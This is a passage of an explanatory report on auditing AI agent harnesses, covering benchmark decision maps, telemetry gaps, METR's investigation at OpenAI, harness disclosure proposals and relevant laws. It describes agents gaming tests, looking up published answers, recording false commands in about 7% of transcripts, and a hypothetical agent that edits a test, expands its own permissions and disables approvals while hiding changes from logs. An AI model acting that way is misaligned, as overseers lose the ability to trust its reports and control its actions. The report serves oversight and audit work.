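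They applied it to ComtradeBench, a benchmark from their own group, in which an agent collects trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. For each harness, they made a map of who controls five decisions: whether to retry after an error, when to request another page, which duplicates to remove, which summary rows to drop, and what to submit. They then compared three arrangements:

- At level L0, the harness makes all five decisions.
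- At L1, the harness handles the mechanical work, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after an error.
- At L2, the model makes all five decisions and writes out the final records itself.

Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to measure and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that the harness leaves to the model. A score can count as evidence of the model's ability only if

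$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

that is, only if the model makes every decision that the benchmark claims to test. The original ComtradeBench failed this condition. Its leaderboard gave Kimi and Claude 97.5 points each, and a simple script with no language model got 96.8.

The benchmark's scorer was also flawed because it checked the submission's format and the agent's description of its own work, but not whether the records were correct. Invented records scored as high as real ones. The researchers therefore changed both the harness and the scorer, and tested seven models on a task with duplicate records. The table shows average scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

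| Model | L0, original scorer | L0, records checked | L2, original scorer | L2, records checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

At L0, all seven models submitted the same data, so a better scorer made no difference. At L2, the original scorer gave Llama more than half the marks for submissions with no correct records. The models' real differences appeared only when the better scorer was used at L2.

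L2 tests more than judgement, though. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records in a separate test at L1 but submitted none at L2, possibly because it failed to write them out. Simply giving a model a decision to make may not produce a useful measurement either. At L1, no model chose to skip in any of 120 runs, so the test couldn't distinguish good choices from bad ones.

The transcripts show why GPT-4o solved the duplicates task in 14 of 30 runs and scored zero in the other 16. The model began every run by requesting page 0, although the service numbered its pages from 1. In the successful runs it eventually tried page 1, while in the failed runs it repeated the same request several times and then submitted an empty file. The error message had indicated that the request was worth retrying, so the repetition was more reasonable than it looks from the requests alone.

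This method needs access to the harness. To fill in the map, an auditor has to read the code or test what the harness does when the model makes a different choice. To compare L0 with L2, the auditor also has to move decisions from one to the other. For a closed product, captured requests can fill in part of the map. For example, if two page requests occur with no model call between them, the harness must have made the second. But if the harness removes duplicates before passing data to the model, a record of the model's input won't contain them, and the auditor may never learn that there was a decision to make.

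Zhang, Motaali and colleagues mark such cases "not probed", which never counts as a pass. An outsider can still run the same model in several harnesses, as the team did with TAU-bench. One model's score changed by 4 tasks out of 15 when the harness changed, but another model's score changed by 2 when a run was repeated in the same harness. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the harness affects scores, and it can't identify which decisions the harness made.

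### When the record is incomplete or wrong

Most of these records come from the system the auditor wants to check. In products built with Anthropic's agent kit, for example, the Claude Code program produces the telemetry and the kit adds none of its own, so a fault in that program could affect both the agent's behaviour and the record of it.

The person using the agent may also control what gets recorded. Before version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, an employee's own settings could send some telemetry away from the company's monitoring system. Anthropic has since changed this, but an employee can still turn off one type of export unless the company locks that setting too. Downloaded projects pose a different risk, because their configuration files may contain settings that redirect telemetry. Codex ignores telemetry settings in those files, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

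Gertler and colleagues point out that if an agent can change its own harness, for example by switching off an approval requirement, it may also be able to leave that change out of the record. Their proposed standard includes a log of such changes, which they want to be append-only and stored where the agent can't write to it.

Codex's session files don't meet that standard by themselves, because they are in the user's own folder. Vaughan suggests copying them regularly to central storage. This protects entries only after they are copied, and only if later copies can't overwrite earlier ones.

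Secure storage preserves whatever the recorder wrote, even if it was false. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, some recorded commands differed from the ones the agents had executed, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An auditor therefore needs to compare the trace with other evidence, such as the state of the files or a network log from outside the agent's environment. Feng and colleagues used this kind of outside evidence in their safety tests.

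Wang and colleagues warn in their A²E paper that recording an agent from outside, by passing its requests through an intermediate program, may change the agent's settings or behaviour. In Claude Code, for example, setting a custom address to record requests could trigger a hidden date marker that changed the prompt. Comparing an inside record with an outside one is still worthwhile, because a single fault is less likely to affect both in the same way.

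### What outside evaluators get to see

For the METR investigation, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fix gaps they had found in the data.

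METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. METR states that nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

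The data still lacked a small part of the relevant activity. It was also too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation process were outside their scope.

This was very good access by current standards, but it concerned internal evaluations, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would let an outsider see of a production harness or of customers' sessions. METR has since argued that a thorough investigation needs more. The Decoder reports that METR's list includes complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data.

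Government testers can get some records without the developer's cooperation. According to Wang and colleagues, UK AISI's Inspect connects to outside harnesses mainly through adapters and programs that pass on the harnesses' model requests. A tester who runs a product this way can capture what its harness sends, as any technically skilled customer can. But the tester would need the developer's cooperation, or the legal power to demand records, to see what the developer's server added or to examine a real customer's session.

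### Privacy, secrets and cost

The records most useful to an auditor are also the most dangerous to keep. A raw request from a coding agent contains the whole conversation, which may include private code, customer data and passwords from files the agent read. Sending every request to a central log creates another copy of this material. Employers could also use the log to watch their staff.

Turning off prompt logging is not enough to prevent this. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry*, warns that Codex's telemetry exports tool results even when it leaves out the user's prompts, and those results can include the contents of sensitive files. Vaughan recommends filtering the data before it leaves the company's systems. A filter that deletes whole tool results could also delete evidence of an attack, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Replacing each password with a label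 would preserve more of the record, although no filter will recognise every secret.

Storage is a weaker objection. The harness resends the conversation on every call, so complete records do grow quickly. If each call adds 1,000 tokens, the requests in a session of 100 calls contain

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 100) = 5{,}050{,}000$$

tokens, about 50 times the length of the final conversation. But at four characters per token, that is only about 20 megabytes of text. A recorder could save most of this space by storing only what changed between requests.

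Analysing the records costs far more than keeping them. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of model credits, or around $300 per transcript, although this also covered experiments. An organisation can't afford that for routine work, but it can keep the records and pay for analysis only when something goes wrong.

A reasonable compromise is for the company to record the harness version, model, settings and every permission decision for all sessions, since these rarely contain secrets. It could keep full requests in separate, encrypted storage for a few weeks and give only investigators access. Claude Code's option to write requests to disk supports part of this, because the telemetry then carries only a pointer to each file. The company would still have to move the files somewhere the agent can't change them and keep them long enough for someone to notice a problem. Anthropic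 took more than six weeks to trace the complaints about Claude Code to their causes.

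## Proposals and laws for harness disclosure

An auditor who wants to reconstruct a session in Claude Code or Codex has to combine several incomplete records. In 2026 researchers proposed standard descriptions of harnesses that would make this easier. Gertler and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed proposal, found no law that requires such a description, though several require overlapping documentation.

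### Five proposals

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a card describing the harness in seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar document called HarnessCard. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes that researchers publish the record of each run along with the rules used to score it.

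*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* offers a template for checking claims that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems. It separates the contributions of the model, the scaffold and the "world reference", which is roughly the outside knowledge available to the agent.

| Proposal | Unit described | Required content | Public or restricted | Changes during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
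| Seven-layer card | The harness behind a benchmark score | Settings for each of the seven layers | Public | No separate record |
| HarnessCard | The agent system behind a research result | Nine fields, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions and test method | Public, but authors can withhold details if they declare it | No separate record |
| Rollout card | Completed runs and their scoring | The run record, the scoring rules and a list of what each score left out | Public, redacted or restricted | Yes, but no required harness fields |
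| Gertler specification | A model and harness, at release and in each run | Twelve fields per release and three per run | Public description, with code and prompts open to authorised reviewers | Yes |
| Model, Scaffold and World Reference | The agent system behind a claimed result | Identity, policy, budget and trace | Public | Possibly, as part of the trace |

HarnessCard requires authors to disclose system instructions, but the seven-layer card has no field for the system prompt. A researcher could fill in all seven layers without mentioning an instruction like the one that told Claude Code to proceed without asking.

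A card can also be hard to fill in properly. Zhang and colleagues published a completed card for the full harness in their coding experiment, and a longer specification of all three harnesses. Neither lists network access, even though their own card requires it. This omission matters because Liu and Han found that some models looked up the published answers when they had web access.

Rollout cards address a different problem, which is that scores are reported without the number of failed or skipped runs. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported this number next to the main score. How these runs are counted can change a comparison. In one pair of published results on SWE-bench Verified, the SWE-agent harness submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks, while the Agentless harness submitted none for 4. The gap between their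 scores was 15.6 points if missing fixes counted as failures and 13.3 if they were excluded.

Keeping the full record also lets later researchers ask new questions. Masters and colleagues reanalysed published results from GAP, a safety benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent's written answer had passed as safe in 4,855 cases, but in 1,002 of those the agent had also made a forbidden tool call. The published files already contained both facts, so the researchers didn't need to run the agents again.

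A rollout card includes a change log with the old value, the new value, who or what made the change, and why. This log could include harness changes, but the format doesn't require them. Gertler and colleagues suggest that their specification could supply the missing content.

### The eight components

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness by function so that an auditor can compare products whose code is organised differently. They illustrate the components with an agent that does research in a web browser.

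| Component | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent divides up the task and when it stops | Compare sources in stages, then stop when the questions are answered |
| Context and memory | What the model receives and what the harness keeps | The question, retrieved pages and working notes |
| Tool and action interfaces | What the agent can do | Search, open pages, extract text from PDFs |
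| Operational knowledge | Lasting instructions and procedures | Prefer primary sources and flag conflicting evidence |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on files, networks and processes | Reach only certain sites and one project folder |
| Permission model | What runs automatically, needs approval or is forbidden | Ask before signing in or uploading a file |
| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the work and records of it | Check that the cited pages support the claims |
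| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Saved progress, retries and time limits | Save after each stage and retry failed page requests |

A function qualifies as a component only if it recurs across systems, can fail separately from the others, and plausibly affects capability, safety, cost or how easily someone can audit the agent.

Sandboxing and permissions can fail separately. An agent confined to one folder can still delete everything in that folder without approval, which is a permission failure inside a working sandbox. If the agent escapes the sandbox, a strict approval policy may no longer contain it. If a developer reports only a "security layer", the buyer can't tell which of these failures could happen. HarnessCard combines sandboxing and permissions in one field, while the seven-layer card puts them in different layers.

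Operational knowledge is the most important component for finding hidden instructions. Developers would have to list the sources of instructions, the order in which they load and the conditions that activate them. An injected reminder is an instruction with an activating condition, so they would have to list it too. They could publicly disclose that the reminder exists and when it appears without publishing its wording.

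Gertler and colleagues drew most of their evidence from coding agents and treat it as a hypothesis that these categories apply more widely. They would revise the list if an important control didn't fit or if independent researchers couldn't apply it consistently.

### Records of releases and runs

For each release, the specification requires the harness's name, its exact version, the model paired with it and a description of each component. It also requires a list of what may and may not change, including who can authorise changes and what enforces the limits. The sample entry for Claude Code lists CLAUDE.md, the choice of model and the permission rules among the parts that may change.

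A release description can't establish what happened in a particular session, because users and administrators change settings. The specification therefore adds three records for each run:

- The run-start record is a copy or hash of the configuration actually in force. (A hash is a fingerprint computed from the data.)
- The material-change record adds an entry whenever the configuration changes, with the old and new values, who or what requested the change, its authorisation, how long it lasted and any reversal.
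- The run-end record gives the final configuration, the outcome, and the files or hashes kept as evidence.

A change is material if it alters any of the eight components, the paired model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The harness doesn't have to record every tool call or reply, so the log should stay much smaller than a full trace. An auditor would still need captured requests to recover the effective context, because compaction, for example, could drop a user's instruction without any change to the configuration.

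The change record is most useful when several small changes add up. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval requirement for that tool. Each step might look minor on its own, but the record would show that the agent had weakened the checks on its work while gaining more power to act.

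### A change record for the discarded reasoning

The Claude Code bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning is a good test of the specification. In this invented example, a programmer starts a session on the morning of 30 March 2026, four days after the faulty change shipped. The programmer leaves at noon and sends a new message at 13:30. The session has been idle for more than an hour, so the harness starts clearing old reasoning. A correct change record would contain this entry:

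| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Context and memory |
| Old value | Keep all earlier reasoning |
| New value | Keep only the latest block (`keep:1`) |
| Requested by | The harness, after 90 minutes without activity |
| Authorisation | Built into the release; no user approval |
| In effect from | 13:30 |
| In effect until | The end of the session |
| Reversal | None |

The bug is visible in the last two lines. According to Anthropic, the harness should have cleared the old reasoning once and then resumed sending the full reasoning history, so a second entry restoring the old value should have appeared at the next request. The run-end record would also have differed from the run-start record, even though the programmer had changed nothing.

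| Date | What happened | What the records would have added |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic shipped the change | A new rule for clearing old reasoning in the release description |
| 30 March | The agent became forgetful in the invented session | The time when the harness began discarding reasoning, available to the user that afternoon |
| Late March to early April | Anthropic took over a week to find the cause | The same missing reversal in many resumed sessions, visible to an auditor with access to their records |
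| 10 April | Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.101 | Reversals in new sessions, confirming the fix |
| 23 April | Anthropic explained the bug publicly | Evidence for checking the explanation |

The programmer could have learned of the change 24 days before Anthropic's explanation. Restarting Claude Code would probably have helped, because the fault lasted only until the program closed. An auditor with records from enough sessions could have identified the pattern within days.

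Without such records, outsiders had to infer changes from behaviour. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls to document the decline. Laurenzo couldn't identify its cause from those files. With change records, Laurenzo could have compared resumed sessions before and after the harness began discarding reasoning.

The example assumes a generous reading of the specification. A developer could argue that the configuration was the rule about idle sessions, which stayed the same throughout, and that applying the rule was not a change. The log would then be empty. To prevent this, the standard would have to define automatic changes to what the model receives as material.

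This also depends on the harness having recorded what it did. If the harness's developers had written the log entry based on their design, they would have written that the clearing happened once. None of the five proposals requires a notice on the user's screen, so the user would have had to know that the record existed and open it.

One of the other two faults in Anthropic's April report, the lower reasoning effort, would have appeared in the specification's run-start record if that record included the model's settings as well as its name. The other, an instruction to write less, would have appeared as a change to operational knowledge on 16 April. If Anthropic had kept the wording private, outsiders would have known that the instructions had changed but not that the new ones limited the length of answers.

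### Objections to the proposals

#### A harness can misreport itself

An agent that can change its own harness may also be able to falsify the log. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the log stored outside the agent's reach, changes recorded at the point where they take effect, and the log regularly compared with the configuration that an independent monitor observes. Checking the sequence of entries would expose gaps, and the developer would have to declare any component that the recorder can't observe.

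Protected storage alone would not have been enough in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. METR's investigators found false entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but did not establish that any agent had successfully altered an earlier entry.

A developer can also misreport its own product. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes a format for sharing evidence between companies. The format lets other parties file records disputing a particular event, but the paper states that it "does not convert producer assertions into ground truth".

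*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) labels each field as measured, taken from configuration, taken from documents, attested by the owner, or absent. A harness description could use the same labels, so that readers could at least see which claims depend on the developer's word. The claim that a sandbox blocks network access is much more credible if someone has tested it than if an employee has only stated it.

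Developers can do such tests themselves. For *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the developer of a harness called Crewroom checked it against a list of 30 items. In one test, the developer forcibly stopped the harness four seconds into a 30-second command and resumed the session. Such testing is better evidence than a written assurance, but the same person wrote the checklist, set the scoring rule and scored the results, and ran most tests only once. Publishing the test procedure would let others repeat it.

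#### Descriptions go out of date

Some open-source harnesses change too often for anyone to reliably update a card by hand. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating the description from the configuration and publishing it as part of each release.

*Harness Handbook* (2026) describes a system that builds a guide to a harness from its source code and updates the guide after every code change. Each detailed entry links to the code. The system is for programmers who need to modify the harness, but a developer could produce disclosure documents in a similar way.

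A guide built from code would still miss settings that operators change outside the code. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University policy report, includes "operational configuration" in its definition of a harness. For Claude Code, that would include the feature flags Anthropic controls from its servers. The run-start record would have to include those flags and any text the server adds, because two users with the same release can have different configurations.

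#### A hash is useful only with the original

A developer could publish a hash of its system prompt without revealing the prompt. A reviewer who later obtained the prompt could hash it and confirm that the result matched the published hash. But nobody can recover the prompt from the hash, so if the developer deleted the prompt, the hash would show only whether the deleted prompt differed from other versions.

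Gertler and colleagues therefore require developers to keep the original files for any hashes, so that authorised reviewers can retrieve them. This would need a fixed retention period, and it would be difficult for customers who have arranged for the developer not to store their data. Those customers would have to keep the session records themselves, while the developer kept its own prompts and code.

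Outsiders already have much of Claude Code's prompt text. If Anthropic published hashes of individual prompt strings, anyone could check them against the strings in Piebald's archive. This wouldn't work for text that never leaves Anthropic's servers.

A hash also needs protection from editing. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for agent tests. Its reports are currently unsigned files, so anyone who handles them could change them. Its developers plan to add digital signatures and hashes of the test description, the agent version and the model names. A signature would show who issued a report and that nobody had altered it since, but the issuer could still sign a false report.

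#### Full publication exposes trade secrets

None of the proposals requires companies to publish everything. The proposal by He and colleagues allows authors to describe a proprietary harness in general terms if they declare what they left out. A rollout card lists the omitted fields and the reason for omitting them, and it labels the published record as complete, redacted, restricted or only a summary of basic facts. Gertler and colleagues would keep source code and private prompts out of the public description.

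Declaring omissions is better than silence because a reader who knows that a company withheld an instruction can ask for it or treat the results with more caution. But a company could withhold so much that the description would be useless. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* addresses this by tying each restricted disclosure to a purpose and a particular recipient, who can object that the evidence is insufficient.

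A workable public description would include the harness version, the models, the default permissions, the conditions that trigger injected text, whether the developer's server can change the context, and the date of each prompt change. These facts would help users and evaluators without giving competitors the code. Reviewers could examine the full prompts and abuse-detection rules under a confidentiality agreement, but a developer that pays the reviewer and controls the final report could limit what the public learns.

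#### Disclosure doesn't prevent selective reporting

A company could test many harnesses and publish only the best result. If it tries twenty equally good harnesses and chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3.7 points above the true level. The company could then describe the winning harness with complete accuracy and still mislead readers.

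Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not solve this problem. Masters and colleagues likewise say that rollout cards don't prevent researchers from choosing favourable measures. Developers would have to report how many harnesses they tried and rerun the chosen one on new tasks.

### What existing laws require

Existing laws regulate particular uses of AI or the developers of particular models. None of the laws below covers every agent, and none requires a standard harness record.

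| Law or code | Who or what it covers | Ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 12 | High-risk AI systems | Usually outside these duties |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model developers that sign it | The underlying model may be covered |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | The underlying model may be covered |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions | Usually outside its documentation duty |
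| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mainly high-impact and generative AI | Notice duties may apply |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's documentation and logging duties apply to whole systems, so they cover the harness if the agent is high-risk. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people for credit. AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices, can also qualify. A programmer's coding agent normally would not qualify, but the same harness could be covered if a company used it to rank job applicants.

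Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that governments authorise to assess products) the information they need to assess compliance. The article does not require the provider to show this documentation to users or publish it.

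Annex IV lists the documentation's minimum contents, which include the system's version and its interaction with other software, according to INNOQ's shortened text, *Annex IV*. Gertler and colleagues note that providers must also describe how they tested the system, which changes they planned in advance and how the components fit together. A description of a harness's compaction, tools and permissions would fit under these headings, but the annex doesn't list those items separately. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a guide to preparing the documentation.

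Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the records must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They could reasonably include permission changes and model switches, but the article doesn't mention either.

The article specifies log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. They need not include a language model's effective context. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that providers must keep logs for at least six months, which would have been long enough to investigate the discarded-reasoning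 bug.

These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they were postponed to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 11* page shows the Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law.

#### The EU code of practice

The EU also has a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that includes the system prompt, and to test the model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use.

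These commitments come closer to harness disclosure than Articles 11 and 12 do, but they are still about the model. A company with a chat app and a coding agent has at least two system prompts, and the code does not clearly require it to submit both or to report each later change. The report goes to regulators, so an outside evaluator may never see the full version.

#### California, Colorado and South Korea

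California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A new version of Claude Code or Codex would probably not require another report unless the model changed too.

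The law's rules on trade secrets could work well for harnesses. A developer may remove trade secrets from a published document, but must describe and justify the removal where possible and keep the full information for five years. Similarly, a developer could publish a description of its harness and keep the supporting files for a reviewer to inspect later.

Colorado's SB 26-189 replaced the state's earlier AI law. According to Gertler and colleagues, it requires developers to document automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions. The law would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that fixes software bugs. The documentation might describe the harness where it affects those decisions, but the law doesn't prescribe a common format.

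South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI. Companies that provide high-impact AI, in fields such as health care and loan assessment, must also manage its risks and keep records of their safety measures. A notice that a coding agent uses AI would not reveal its injected reminders. Records for a high-impact agent would be more useful to an auditor, especially if they included permission rules and human approvals.

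Gertler and colleagues argue that a shared harness format could help companies meet these different duties. A company could generate one technical record and use the relevant parts for each law. Regulators would still have to decide which harness changes matter for a hiring system, a medical device or a general-purpose model.

### Leaderboards and large buyers

Gertler and colleagues think that, without a legal requirement, leaderboard operators and institutional buyers are the most likely to enforce disclosure. Operators could reject scores that lack a harness description, and buyers could refuse to buy an agent without one.

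Proponents compare harness disclosure to the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. In 2021, Executive Order 14028 made these lists part of the US government's effort to secure the software it buys. Buyers can use the list to check whether a product contains a component with a known security flaw, without seeing the product's source code. The precedent therefore supports partial disclosure in a standard format.

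Harnesses are harder to describe with a bill of materials than ordinary software is. Many products share software components, so one warning about a faulty component can help thousands of buyers, but a system prompt or compaction rule may exist in only one product, and its wording can matter as much as the version number. A list made at release also can't show what changed during a session. The bill of materials spread partly because the government is a very large customer, and harness disclosure has no comparable backer yet.

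#### Leaderboards

A leaderboard organiser can easily require entrants to disclose their harness when it is open. The organiser could ask for a link to the exact code, the complete prompt and all the settings, then rerun a few tasks to check them. Rollout cards would also let the organiser apply a different scoring rule without paying for new runs. The records for 1,980 runs of a customer service benchmark, released publicly by Masters and colleagues, take up only about 180 megabytes.

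Full disclosure is harder to require for closed products, because a company might withdraw its product from a leaderboard that insisted on full prompts, and users would lose a useful comparison. The organiser could instead capture the requests itself and mark anything added on the server as unknown. It could also list fully described entries separately. A developer with a strong product would then have a reason to disclose more, though the leaderboard would have no control over later changes to the product.

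#### Buyers

A buyer has more influence over everyday use because it can require records of its own sessions. It could ask the vendor to provide the run-start and change records, give notice before changing default permissions, and keep old prompts for a fixed period. It could also reserve the right to send in an independent reviewer after a serious incident. Wan and colleagues' survey suggests that business customers already obtain more information than consumers.

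Buyers could use the proposed profile for financial services as a model. It names an accountable owner, states which actions the agent may take and requires signatures from both the owner and the issuer. It also has an expiry date, which would stop a customer from relying indefinitely on an old assessment. But a harness could change many times before the profile expired, so the contract would need to require a new assessment after important changes as well as after a set period.

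Small customers and individual users can't negotiate such terms. They would benefit if vendors built the records for large customers and then included them in every version of the product, but vendors could instead reserve the records for expensive plans.

#### Adoption so far

Almost all the public evidence of adoption comes from the people proposing these formats. Zhang and colleagues completed a card for their own experiment, and their paper appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. For HarnessCard, He and colleagues filled in a card for an imaginary coding agent, but they have not yet tested the format with authors or reviewers. Anthropic does not appear to have published its own version of the Claude Code entry that Gertler and colleagues compiled.

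Rollout cards are the most developed of the five formats. Masters and colleagues released software for producing them and 21 sets of records, but only 11 of these contain full traces of multi-step runs. Most of the others cover single answers or preserve only part of the original evidence. No major leaderboard or large public contract appears to require any of the five formats.
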